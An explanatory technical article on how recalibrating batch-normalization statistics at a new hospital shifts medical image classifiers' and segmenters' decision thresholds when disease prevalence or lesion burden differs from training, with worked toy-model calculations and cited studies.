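# How disease prevalence and lesion burden distort batch-normalization statistics recomputed on a hospital's images

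## Batch normalization, recalibration and the patients in a hospital's batch

Batch normalization is a layer in many neural networks that classify medical images or outline disease in them. It keeps the network's internal signals at roughly the same average and spread. After training, it does this using averages stored from the training images. If another hospital's scanner produces brighter images or stronger contrast, the internal signals shift and the stored averages no longer fit them. A simple and popular fix is to recompute the averages on the new hospital's images, which requires no labels and changes nothing else in the network.

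The recomputed averages depend on the patients as well as the scanner. If the new hospital's images contain more or less tumour than the training images, the averages shift even when both hospitals use the same type of scanner. Recomputing them can then remove part of the signal that the network uses to find disease. How much this harms performance depends on the disease, the model and the images used to recompute the averages.

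### What the layer computes

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, one per position in the image, and each number gives the strength of some pattern at that position: an edge, a texture, in later layers perhaps something close to "spiky mass". Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed normalizing these numbers channel by channel as a way to train networks faster. For a batch of N images whose channel has height H and width W, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, write the channel's mean and variance as

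$$\mu=\frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}x_{nhw},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x_{nhw}-\mu\right)^2,$$

and the layer then outputs

$$y_{nhw}=\gamma\,\frac{x_{nhw}-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Each channel has its own learned scale γ and offset β. The constant ε, usually between 0.00001 and 0.001, prevents division by zero.

The sums run over images and positions, but not across channels. With 64 images and 56 × 56 positions per channel, 200,704 numbers go into each channel's mean and variance. Each number has equal weight, whether it comes from healthy tissue, a tumour or the black background around the patient.

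During training the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. Meanwhile it keeps a running average of both, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Batch Normalization*, write as

$$\mu_r \leftarrow \lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\mu_r,\qquad \sigma_r^2 \leftarrow \lambda\sigma^2+(1-\lambda)\sigma_r^2,$$

with λ a small weight on the newest batch. When training ends, the running averages freeze, and the layer uses them for every later image. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted it this way so that a prediction would depend only on the image itself and not on whatever else shared its batch.

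Machine-learning researchers call the training data the "source" and the data from the site using the model the "target", so the frozen means and variances are the source statistics. Recalibration replaces them with means and variances computed on unlabelled target images. The convolution weights stay the same, as do γ and β in the basic version. (Recalibration can also mean making predicted probabilities accurate, which is a different operation.) Some versions compute the new statistics once, over all available target images. Others recompute them for each batch, so a patient's result depends on the other patients in the batch, which Ioffe and Szegedy had set out to avoid.

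The method is still in everyday use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes replacing source statistics with those of the target batch as the first step of normalization-based adaptation. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), which presents a system that adapts medical imaging models to new sites, includes the method as "BN reset". Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only forward passes through the network, with no further training.

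### Why recalibration removes a scanner effect

Suppose a new scanner multiplies every value in a channel by a positive number a and adds b, while the patients stay the same. The channel's mean becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation becomes aσ. Leaving out ε, the recalibrated layer computes

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is the value that the old scanner would have given. Both a and b have gone.

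In a hypothetical example, the channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the source, so a position with the value 12 normalizes to (12 − 10)/2 = 1. The new scanner has a = 1.5 and b = 4, so the same tissue gives 22. With source statistics, the layer returns (22 − 10)/2 = 6, far outside the range that the later layers received in training. With recalibrated statistics, mean 19 and standard deviation 3, it returns (22 − 19)/3 = 1, as before.

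A change of brightness and contrast in the image reaches the first channels as a scale and a shift. A convolution is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so if every pixel value goes from v to av + b, the output becomes a times the old output plus a constant, except at the image border, where padding interferes. If a batch-normalization layer comes next, it cancels the change, and every later layer receives what it would have received from the old scanner. Ioffe and Szegedy had pointed out that the layer likewise cancels two changes in the network's own parameters, a constant added just before the layer and a factor applied to all the weights.

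Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) state in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that recalibration eliminates a "diagonal affine shift", in which each channel has its own scale and offset and no channel affects another. Real equipment also introduces blur, noise and nonlinear contrast settings, which don't fit that description. For these, recalibration restores only the mean and spread of each channel.

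The derivation also assumes that the patient mix stays the same. The target mean is aμ + b only if the target patients would have averaged μ on the old scanner. Suppose the channel responds to disease, and the new hospital has more of it, so that its patients would have averaged 11 on the old scanner instead of 10. On the new scanner they average 1.5 × 11 + 4 = 20.5. Even with the standard deviation held at 3, the position above now normalizes to (22 − 20.5)/3 = 0.5 instead of 1. Recalibration has removed the scanner effect along with half of that position's signal, which in effect moves the model's decision threshold.

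### Where the method came from, and what it assumes

Ioffe and Szegedy ended their 2015 paper by wondering whether a network could adapt to new kinds of data with "just a recomputation of the population means and variances". Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) and named the method AdaBN. They hypothesized that a network's weights store information about labels, while its normalization statistics store information specific to a dataset. In a pilot experiment, they recorded the means and variances of one layer for batches of 64 pictures from two photograph collections with the same object classes. From these statistics alone, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. AdaBN improved accuracy modestly, raising the average from 75.5% to 76.7% on Office-31, a benchmark of office objects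 photographed in three settings.

The larger gains came in 2020. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) gave X-ray images and histology slides from different acquisition systems as a motivating case, but ran their tests on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with artificially added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. Recalibration cut the error score of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.7 to 62.2, measured relative to the errors of an older network. Nado and colleagues reported similar benefits at the same time and found that about 100 images were enough.

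All this work assumes that source and target differ only in appearance. Schneider and colleagues and Nado and colleagues both formalize this as covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, p(x), changes but the probability of a label given the image, p(y | x), does not. This assumption is still the default in medical imaging. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024) use it as their standard definition of a shift in *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, although they also list patient populations among the things that differ between hospitals.

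A change in prevalence, the share of images or patients with the disease, generally breaks the assumption. For example, a faint shadow may be equally common on the mammograms of women with and without cancer. A woman with that shadow has a 50% chance of cancer in a clinic where half the women have cancer, but a 0.6% chance in a screening programme where 6 in 1,000 women do, so p(y | x) differs for the same image. According to Vianna and colleagues, recalibration rests on the premise that changes in a channel's activations are mostly unwanted, and therefore removes them, though some of those changes ought to reach the output.

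ImageNet-C could not have exposed this problem. It contains the same 50,000 photographs under each corruption, so the full corrupted set has the same mix of classes as the clean one. The 2020 results are good evidence that recalibration corrects for changes in appearance when the class mix stays the same, but they don't show what happens when it changes.

Even when the class mix is stable, recalibration can lower accuracy if there is little to correct. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set with class frequencies matched to the original, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3%. They attributed the drop to the source statistics still describing the new images well. *MedAdaptAgent* describes a similar problem in medicine, citing a recent segmentation benchmark in which adaptation methods frequently made individual transfers worse.

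### How much disease a batch contains

Disease prevalence differs far more between hospital datasets than photograph benchmarks would suggest. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a model developed at Duke University on mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes detection software. The share of malignant cases was 46% in the Duke test set, 26% at Emory and nearly 100% at iCAD. The gap between two institutions is smaller in the liver ultrasound data of Vianna and colleagues.

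| Dataset | Diseased | Share | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses, Duke | 36 of 78 images | 46% | GE, some Hologic |
| Breast masses, Emory | 27 of 103 images | 26% | Hologic only |
| Breast masses, iCAD | 447 of 449 masses | 99.6% | GE, Hologic, Siemens |
| Fatty liver, training site | most of 7,529 images | 84% | seven devices |
| Fatty liver, second site | most of 550 images | 69% | one machine |

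These figures describe research datasets, and much of the pattern comes from how people assembled them. Every breast mass had been biopsied, so the cases without cancer are benign masses, not healthy breasts. The iCAD set is almost all cancer because the company built it for cancer detection and outlined the lesion almost exclusively where the biopsy was positive. A hospital that recalibrates on whatever annotated or archived images it has could easily end up with a similarly skewed set.

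Duke and Emory differed in both cancer prevalence and scanner make, which is listed in the equipment column, so a channel mean computed on the Emory images would reflect both differences.

In the liver data, 84% of the training site's images come from patients with fatty liver, but these patients make up only 142 of the site's 199 (71%), close to the second site's 69%. Patients with fatty liver at the training site must therefore have contributed more images each, on average, than those without. Batch statistics are computed over images, so two hospitals with nearly the same share of patients with a disease can still give the layer different proportions of diseased images.

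Screening lies at the other extreme. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported 338 cancers among 53,043 women with AI support (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 without it (5.0 per 1,000). Rates are similar elsewhere. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 for a Korean study, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives 5.7 to 6.7 for Germany and 7.0 to 8.2 for Denmark.

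Screening detects slightly fewer cancers than are present in the images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the MASAI women and found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. Some of those tumours were presumably present at screening and others grew later, so the true prevalence in the AI group was probably between 6.4 and 8 per 1,000.

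Six cancers per 1,000 women is a reasonable, slightly low round figure. If women arrive in random order and each contributes one image, a batch of n images has a 0.994ⁿ chance of containing no cancer, which is 68% for a batch of 64 and 5% for a batch of 500. At 8 per 1,000, those chances fall to 60% and 2%, so at either rate most batches of 64 contain no cancer and nearly all batches of 500 contain at least one.

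A batch of 64 cannot have the true prevalence of 0.6%. With no cancers its prevalence is 0%, and with one it is already 1.6%, more than twice the true figure. A hospital sample of 100 images, the number that sufficed for Nado and colleagues, would contain no cancer 55% of the time. They were measuring the effect of a corruption on photographs, which is easier than getting a representative sample of a rare disease.

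Real batches may well be less representative than random ones. A screening examination normally includes two views of each breast, so 64 images may come from only 16 women, which raises the chance that a batch contains no cancer to 91%. Working routines can also group sick patients together, for instance when a clinic reads the images of all its recalled women in one session.

### Three batches

Three kinds of batch cover most of what can go wrong. They differ in prevalence and in lesion burden, the share of pixels that are diseased. For example, if all 64 women in a batch each had a tumour covering 1% of her image, prevalence would be 100% but lesion burden would be 1%.

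The all-healthy batch holds 64 screening mammograms from 64 women without cancer, so prevalence and lesion burden are both zero. This is the ordinary case in screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week and that most show no sign of cancer. The batch becomes a problem when developers trained the model on a collection rich in cancer, because tumour tissue then contributes substantially to the source statistics but not to the new ones.

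In the heavy-disease batch, nearly every image shows disease, as in the iCAD set, and the disease may also fill much of the frame. Images cropped closely around a mass have a high lesion burden, as do scans of a diffuse condition such as fatty liver, which changes tissue throughout the organ. In such a batch, the disease largely determines the mean that the layer subtracts.

The rare-finding batch has 63 healthy women and one with a small cancer. At a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, about 26% of random batches of 64 contain exactly one woman with cancer. If the tumour covers 1% of its image, it accounts for about 31 of the 200,704 positions in a 56 × 56 channel, or one in 6,400. Unless the channel responds to the tumour with extreme values, the mean and variance are almost the same as in the all-healthy batch, even though this batch includes a patient whose cancer the model can miss.

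## How prevalence moves the decision threshold

A single channel and two groups of patients, one healthy and one diseased, are enough to calculate how far and in which direction recalibration moves a decision threshold. The result comes from algebra, not patient measurements, so its percentages illustrate a mechanism and don't predict any real product's error rate.

### One channel, two groups of patients

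Suppose each image contributes one number, x, to the channel. In healthy patients, x follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². In diseased patients, x is also normally distributed, with mean m + D and the same variance. If a share p of the images in the batch come from diseased patients, the batch mean is (1 − p)m + p(m + D) = m + pD.

The variance has two parts. Patients vary within their own group, which contributes s². The groups also lie apart, with the healthy mean pD below the batch mean and the diseased mean (1 − p)D above it. That contributes (1 − p)(pD)² + p((1 − p)D)², or p(1 − p)D². Together,

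$$\mu(p)=m+pD,\qquad \sigma^2(p)=s^2+p(1-p)D^2.$$

Now let a new scanner turn every x into ax + b, with a positive. Recalibration cancels a and b, as shown earlier, and the layer computes

$$ \frac{x-m-pD}{\sqrt{s^2+p(1-p)D^2}}.$$

The prevalence p remains in both the numerator and the denominator, so a patient's normalized value depends on how many other patients in the batch are ill. With m = 0, s = 1 and D = 3, an average healthy patient's value normalizes to −0.83 in a batch where half the patients are diseased, −0.22 where 10% are, and 0 where none are.

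### The effective threshold

Recalibration leaves the later layers as they were, including whatever cutoff they apply to the normalized value. Suppose that cutoff corresponded to a threshold t on the original scale, meaning the channel's raw values on the source scanner. In normalized units it is (t − μ_S)/σ_S, where S marks the source statistics. After recalibration an image passes the same cutoff when (x − μ_T)/σ_T exceeds it, with T for target. Solving for x gives the effective threshold:

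$$t_{\text{eff}}=\mu_T+\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_S}\,(t-\mu_S).$$

Since a and b cancel, μ_T and σ_T here are the values that the target patients would have produced on the source scanner.

This example again uses m = 0, s = 1 and D = 3, with a source prevalence of 50% and a threshold of 1.5, midway between the groups. Sensitivity (the share of diseased patients above the threshold) and specificity (the share of healthy patients below it) are both 93%. The threshold equals the source mean, so the last term of the formula is zero and the effective threshold is the target mean, 3p.

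| Target prevalence | Effective threshold | Sensitivity | False positives among the healthy | Error-minimizing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no diseased patients | 50% | flag nobody |
| 10% | 0.3 | 99.7% | 38% | 2.23 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 93% | 7% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 62% | 0.3% | 0.77 |

In the all-healthy batch, the threshold lands on the healthy average, so half of the healthy patients are above it. This is true for any D, so even a channel that separated the groups perfectly would flag half of an all-healthy batch. At 10% prevalence, a stronger channel has a somewhat lower false-positive rate, but its rate at the original threshold would also have been lower. With D = 6, the rate is 27%, compared with 0.1% at the original threshold.

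When the threshold is not at the source mean, the change in spread also matters. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a breast cancer model on a collection in which 22.7% of images were positive and tested it on screening sets with about 2%. They did not recalibrate batch normalization, but their prevalences give a realistic gap to put into the formula. With D = 3 and the threshold still at 1.5, going from 22.7% to 2% moves the effective threshold to 0.61 and raises false positives from 7% to 27%. Updating the mean alone would have moved it to 0.88, with 19% false positives. The rest of the increase comes from the variance, which shrinks when nearly everyone in the batch is healthy, so an image the same distance above the mean gets a higher normalized value.

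*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) gives an example of this calculation. It starts with two equally common classes, distributed as N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), and a classifier that checks whether x is above zero. The share of the lower class then rises to 7/8, while both class distributions stay the same. The overall mean falls to −3/2, and moving it back to zero shifts the lower class from N(−2, 1) to N(−1/2, 1), much closer to the boundary. In the notation used here, m = −2, D = 4 and p falls from 1/2 to 1/8. The error rate would have stayed at 2.3% without the correction, but rises to 27% with it, and almost all the new errors fall on the class that became more common. Matching the variance too makes no difference in this example, because the threshold is at the source mean.

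### A correction in the wrong direction

When prevalence changes, recalibrating the batch-normalization statistics moves the decision threshold in the wrong direction.

To make as few errors as possible, the threshold should be where a diseased patient and a healthy patient are equally likely. Below that point most patients are healthy, and above it most are diseased. Setting the two densities equal, each weighted by its group's share, gives

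$$t^{*}=m+\frac{D}{2}+\frac{s^2}{D}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

As the disease becomes rarer, the logarithm grows and t* rises, because concluding that a patient is ill requires stronger evidence when few patients have the disease. The batch mean falls at the same time, which lowers the recalibrated threshold. At 10% prevalence, the error-minimizing threshold is 2.23 and the recalibrated threshold is 0.3. At 90%, they are 0.77 and 2.7.

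In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, the original threshold of 1.5 gives about 60 false alarms and 7 missed cases. Recalibration gives 344 false alarms and usually no missed cases. The error-minimizing threshold gives 12 false alarms and 22 missed cases.

Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove the general result in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* for a source with equally common classes and a threshold midway between them. If only the class proportions change, moving the threshold to the new mean always raises the error rate. Their proof uses the fact that the error rate has a single minimum, at t*, and rises steadily on either side. The old threshold lies between t* and the new mean, so moving it to the new mean takes it farther from t*.

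If the threshold moves the wrong way, moving it the opposite way should help, and it does in a similar toy model. In *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning*, Bao, Wei and colleagues (2023) use classes N(−1, 0.8²) and N(1, 0.8²) and raise the share of the upper class from 1/2 to 5/6. They then vary an adaptation rate, where 0 keeps the source statistics, 1 replaces them with those of the batch, and a negative rate moves them away from those of the batch. Any positive rate lowers accuracy in their example. Calculating from these distributions gives an accuracy of 89% with no adaptation, 71% with full replacement and 93% at a rate of about −0.8.

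Bao and colleagues also used an algorithm to learn these rates from labelled photographs. The learned rates for means and variances were positive when the photographs differed in appearance and negative when they differed in class mix. This is evidence from a real network that the sign is right, but the photographs were not medical, and a negative rate would magnify any scanner effect present.

The error-minimizing threshold t* may not be the right target, because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, t* is 3.2, and a model using it would miss 58% of the cancers, which is too many for any screening programme. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, recommend choosing decisions by expected cost, which weights each kind of error by how much harm it does and how often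 it occurs. In the one-channel model, counting a missed patient as k times as bad as a false alarm lowers t* by (s²/D) ln k. At 10% prevalence, the original threshold of 1.5 is then best if k = 9, while the recalibrated threshold of 0.3 is best only if k is about 330. Some clinic might choose that weighting, but recalibration would impose it by accident and would impose a different one on the next batch.

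A site that wants fixed sensitivity should keep the threshold at 1.5. Sensitivity depends only on the diseased patients and specificity only on the healthy ones, so both stay at 93% at any prevalence, as long as each group's distribution stays the same. Thresholds for medical models are often chosen to meet such targets. Roschewitz and colleagues, for example, set theirs where sensitivity equals specificity.

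An unchanged threshold does not stay optimal for every measure, though. Godau and colleagues tuned thresholds on balanced data for 24 two-class medical tasks, then tested them on data where one class was up to ten times as common as the other. The thresholds were no longer optimal for measures such as accuracy. A hospital that knows its prevalence can compensate with prior correction, which rescales the predicted probabilities and, unlike recalibration, moves the threshold towards t*.

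### When the scanner effect is large enough

A hospital usually considers recalibration because its scanner differs, in which case keeping the source statistics also has a cost. Suppose the new scanner adds b to every value and leaves the scale alone, and the threshold t is at the source mean. With source statistics, an image counts as diseased when x + b exceeds t, so the effective threshold is t − b. With recalibration it is t + (p_T − p_S)D. Recalibration therefore leaves the threshold closer to its original position when

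$$|b|>|p_T-p_S|\,D.$$

Recomputing the statistics helps only if the scanner offset exceeds the change in prevalence times D, the effect of disease on the channel. If D = 3 and prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the break-even offset is 1.2, which is more than one standard deviation of the healthy patients. With the same D, it would be 0.6 for the Duke and Emory mammograms, where cancer prevalence is 46% and 26%.

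The rule is exact for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, if the threshold is also midway between the groups. If what matters is the total number of errors, the direction of the offset matters as well as its size. At 10% prevalence, an offset of +1.2 cancels the fall in the mean due to prevalence, so the new hospital's raw average is 1.5, the same as at the source. Recalibration then changes nothing, and both options give an effective threshold of 0.3. With an offset of −1.2, keeping the source statistics puts the effective threshold at 2.7. Among 1,000 patients, that means 38 missed cases and 3 false alarms, against the 344 false alarms of recalibration. No negative offset, however large, would make recalibration the better choice by this count, because a model that flagged nobody would make only 100 errors. Such a model would be useless, so total errors are a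 poor way to judge a diagnostic model.

Jhawar and Wang compare two cases in which the mean moves by the same amount. In the first, a real offset moves the mean while the class mix stays the same, so moving the threshold to the new mean is right. In the second, prevalence alone moves the mean, so moving the threshold is wrong. With the numbers used here, a scanner that lowers every value by 1.2 and a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10% both bring the mean down to 0.3. Recalibration cuts the error rate from 19% to 7% at the hospital with the scanner offset, but raises it from 7% to 34% at the hospital with lower prevalence.

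To show when recomputing the statistics helps, Burns and Steinhardt describe a channel that responds to green and is useful for identifying frogs. If every photograph becomes greener, only a very green one is still good evidence of a frog, so the network should measure green against the new average. But if the collection simply contains more frogs, the old average was still the right one to use.

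Batch size also sets a minimum offset below which correction does harm, even when the new hospital's true prevalence matches the source, because the mean of a small batch is noisy. Jhawar and Wang prove that for balanced classes, correcting and not correcting are equally good at exactly one offset, which for a large batch of n independent cases is close to the source standard deviation divided by √n. Here that is 1.80/√n, or about 0.23 for a batch of 64 and 0.08 for a batch of 500. The gap between the two groups accounts for 2.25 of the source variance of 3.25, so most of the noise is chance variation in how many ill patients the batch contains, which a more precise scanner would not reduce.

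### Why the AUC can miss the harm

Researchers often summarize a diagnostic model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It doesn't depend on a threshold or, as Godau and colleagues note, on prevalence, so it is attractive for comparing hospitals.

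Within one batch, recalibration subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change how patients rank. In the one-channel model, the AUC is 0.98 both before and after recalibration at any prevalence from 10% to 90%. AUCs reported for each hospital after recalibration on its own images would therefore not reveal a problem, even where false positives had risen from 7% to 38%. The AUC is undefined for an all-healthy batch because calculating it requires at least one patient from each group.

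Medical data confirm that a threshold can fail while ranking holds up, although the cause in this case was a change of scanner, not recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues applied their mammography model to images from three other manufacturers' scanners. The AUC generalized well, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity at the preset threshold shifted substantially. On one scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.30. It rose to 0.65 after they mapped that scanner's scores onto the original scanner's score distribution. The mapping kept the scores in the same order, so the AUC did not change. The method assumes that the two sites have roughly the same prevalence, and they advise against applying it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

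Normalization can change how patients from different batches rank against each other, because each batch has its own mean and spread. Suppose one batch has 10% prevalence and another has 90%. A healthy patient in the first has a raw value of 1.0, which normalizes to (1.0 − 0.3)/1.35 = 0.52. A diseased patient in the second has a raw value of 2.5, which normalizes to (2.5 − 2.7)/1.35 = −0.15. The healthy patient now ranks above the diseased one, although the raw values had them in the right order. If the two batches are the same size, the AUC over all their patients falls from 0.98 before normalization to 0.73 after it.

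The pooled figure is low mainly because most of the diseased patients come from the batch that lowered their scores, while most of the healthy patients come from the batch that didn't. An evaluation can detect the problem by pooling scores over batches with different prevalence, or by reporting sensitivity and specificity at a threshold chosen in advance. If a hospital recalibrates for each batch and ranks its worklist by score, the problem also makes a patient's place in the queue depend partly on who else was in the batch.

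### What more channels and more layers change

Jhawar and Wang's model is one-dimensional, whereas a real network has hundreds of channels and many normalization layers. They describe the model as a study of a mechanism, not a literal account of every adaptation method.

Using more channels does not reduce the effect. Consider nine channels with independent noise, each with D = 1 and s = 1. Each channel alone has 69% sensitivity and specificity at the midpoint. Their sum separates the groups by 9 with a standard deviation of 3, which is the same gap of three standard deviations as before. An all-healthy batch moves the mean of each channel by only 0.5, but it moves the sum by 4.5, or 1.5 of the sum's standard deviations. The noise partly cancels in the sum, while the shifts all go in the same direction, so a small shift in every channel can add up to the full displacement of the threshold.

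With more than two classes, the network mistakes patients in the common class mainly for the classes closest to it. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, place four classes at the corners of a rectangle and shift them all by the same amount, as a scanner might. Subtracting the new mean removes the shift completely if the class mix is unchanged. If one class becomes more common at the expense of the class in the opposite corner, the mean moves towards it. When its share grows from 25% to 40%, subtracting the mean leaves it 30% closer to the centre. The network then mistakes this class for others more often than it mistakes others for this class, and it most often picks the class at the nearest corner. By analogy, a model that grades disease severity would probably mistake the most common grade for the adjacent ones.

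The harm is also less even across classes than in the one-channel model, where both groups move by the same amount. Vianna and colleagues point out that in the late layers of a well-trained classifier, each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If a batch consists mostly of one class, subtracting the batch mean moves that class's cluster towards the decision boundary and barely affects the others. In early layers the classes overlap, so D is small and the class mix has little effect.

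The argument that ranking survives doesn't hold when nonlinear steps follow normalization. In many networks, a rectifier after the normalization layer replaces every negative value with zero. If γ is positive and β is zero, the rectifier zeroes every value below the effective threshold. With source statistics, 7% of diseased patients end up at zero. After recalibration on a batch with 90% prevalence, 38% do, and this channel no longer separates them from healthy patients at zero. The AUC of the rectified values falls from 0.96 to 0.81. In a batch with 10% prevalence, the loss doesn't occur, because the threshold has moved down and nearly all diseased patients stay above it. Resetting the final threshold won't recover the information lost at 90% prevalence.

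The errors from successive normalization layers do not simply add up either. If only linear operations lie between two of these layers, the second removes any constant offset that the first introduced. Unequal changes of scale remain and alter how much each channel contributes to the next layer. If there are rectifiers in between, the final shift depends on the weights, and no general formula gives its size or even its direction.

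A change in the mix of patients within a class can cause the same errors as a change in prevalence. Burns and Steinhardt construct a class with two subgroups, N(−9, 1) and N(−1, 1), and a threshold at zero. When the share of the far subgroup grows from a half to three quarters, restoring the class's original mean and variance moves the near subgroup's mean across the threshold, from −1 to about +1.9. With the signs reversed, the far subgroup could represent patients with severe disease and the near one patients with mild disease. Recalibration could then cause a hospital that sees more severe cases to miss its mild ones, even if its prevalence matched the source exactly.

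## How lesion burden suppresses lesions in segmentation and detection

A segmentation model labels each pixel as diseased or healthy, and a detection model marks where the lesions are. Both make decisions about positions in an image rather than whole patients. Batch normalization pools over positions as well as images, so the two-group calculation still applies if prevalence is replaced by lesion burden f, the fraction of all positions in the batch that are diseased.

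### A ceiling on how far a lesion can stand out

Suppose that healthy positions in a channel have mean m and standard deviation s, and that diseased positions have the same spread around m + D. The batch mean is then m + fD and the variance is s² + f(1 − f)D². After normalization, the average diseased position has the value

$$h=\frac{(1-f)D}{\sqrt{s^2+f(1-f)D^2}},$$

which is the lesion's height above the batch average. As f grows from zero, the mean moves towards the lesions and shrinks the numerator. The gap between diseased and healthy tissue also adds to the variance, so the layer divides by a larger number.

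If D is very large, s hardly matters and D cancels, which leaves a ceiling of

$$h_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

A more intense lesion can't exceed this ceiling because it also increases the standard deviation. With f = 20%, the ceiling is 2. A lesion with D = 5 and s = 1 reaches 1.8, and doubling D to 10 raises that only to 1.9.

The table uses D = 5 and s = 1. Its last column is for a network trained at f = 1% and then recalibrated on a batch with the diseased fraction shown. The network's threshold was set in training at 2.5, midway between healthy and diseased tissue.

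| Diseased fraction f | Lesion height | Ceiling | Average healthy tissue | Diseased pixels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 | 9.9 | −0.04 | 99% |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.4 | −0.17 | 93% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.28 | 71% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.45 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 1.0 | −0.93 | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.5 | −1.8 | under 0.1% |

The percentages in the last column depend on the normal distribution, but the ceiling holds for any distribution because the variance between two groups can't exceed the total variance. The ceiling applies to the average of all diseased positions in the batch, so one unusually intense lesion can exceed it if the others are fainter.

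A low height does harm only if the lesion burden differs from that of the training batches. If the burden is the same, the network learned its later weights from lesions of that height. At f = 20%, the effective threshold for the network in the table rises from 2.5 to 5.9, above the average lesion value of 5.

The opposite change produces false positives. When a network trained at f = 20% is recalibrated at f = 1%, its threshold falls from 2.5 to 0.8 and it labels 21% of healthy pixels as diseased. This could easily happen, because developers often train on patches selected for containing disease. In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cut images of colorectal cancer tissue into patches and discarded those with less than 1% tumour. They filtered both the source and target data, but a hospital that recalibrated on every patch from its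 own slides would include all the tumour-free tissue.

The diseased fraction also differs between layers of the same network. Segmentation networks typically shrink the image several times before restoring it to full size. After four halvings, a 256 × 256 image becomes a 16 × 16 grid. A lesion 5 pixels across covers about 0.03% of the original image, but a channel that responds to it in the small grid does so over at least one position, or 0.4% of the grid.

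### Small lesions, borders and the other patients

Because f is averaged over the batch, a few patients with extensive disease can dominate it. Suppose a batch has eight patients, each with a small lesion that covers 0.1% of the image and has a height of 4.9. If one patient is replaced by someone with disease over 40% of the image, f rises to about 5% and the height of the remaining small lesions drops to 3.2. With two such replacements it drops to 2.5, although the remaining patients' images have not changed.

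A higher threshold also moves the outline of a lesion inwards. Pixels at a blurred border mix healthy and diseased tissue, so their values lie between those of the two. In the example, the original threshold of 2.5 puts the outline where pixels are half diseased. At f = 5% the effective threshold is 3.5, which puts the outline where pixels are 70% diseased. If the border is 5 pixels wide, the outline moves by about 1 pixel.

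The same shift removes a larger fraction of a small lesion than of a large one. A round lesion 10 pixels across shrinks to 8 and loses 36% of its area, while one 40 pixels across shrinks to 38 and loses 10%. Segmentation studies usually report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. The score would be 0.78 for the small lesion and 0.95 for the large one. If a lesion is so small that even its central pixels are only 60% diseased, those pixels have an average value of 3. This value is above the original threshold but below the new one, so most or all of the lesion disappears.

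Suppression affects detection less than segmentation when lesions are large, since a detector may need only one position above the threshold. At f = 20%, 18% of diseased pixels still pass, so the chance that at least one pixel passes is 99.8% for a 30-pixel lesion and 55% for a 4-pixel lesion. These figures assume that the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent. In real images it is correlated, so the larger lesion would have fewer independent chances to pass the threshold.

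### Diffuse disease

Some diseases fill much of the image, such as fatty liver, lung consolidation (fluid or other material replacing the air in part of the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A batch of such images contains little normal tissue to contrast with the disease.

At f = 80%, diseased and healthy tissue are still 2.2 units apart after normalization, but zero is now much closer to the diseased value. Diseased tissue is at 0.45 and healthy tissue is at −1.8. If every position is diseased, the normalized average is zero and the standard deviation comes only from s, as in a batch with no disease. Later layers then cannot use this channel to tell the two batches apart.

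With fatty liver, much depends on how the images are framed. A hypothetical network is trained on images cropped tightly to the liver, 84% of them from patients with the disease, again with D = 5, s = 1 and a threshold midway between the groups. It classifies 79% of positions as fatty whether it is recalibrated on a batch of only fatty livers or only healthy ones.

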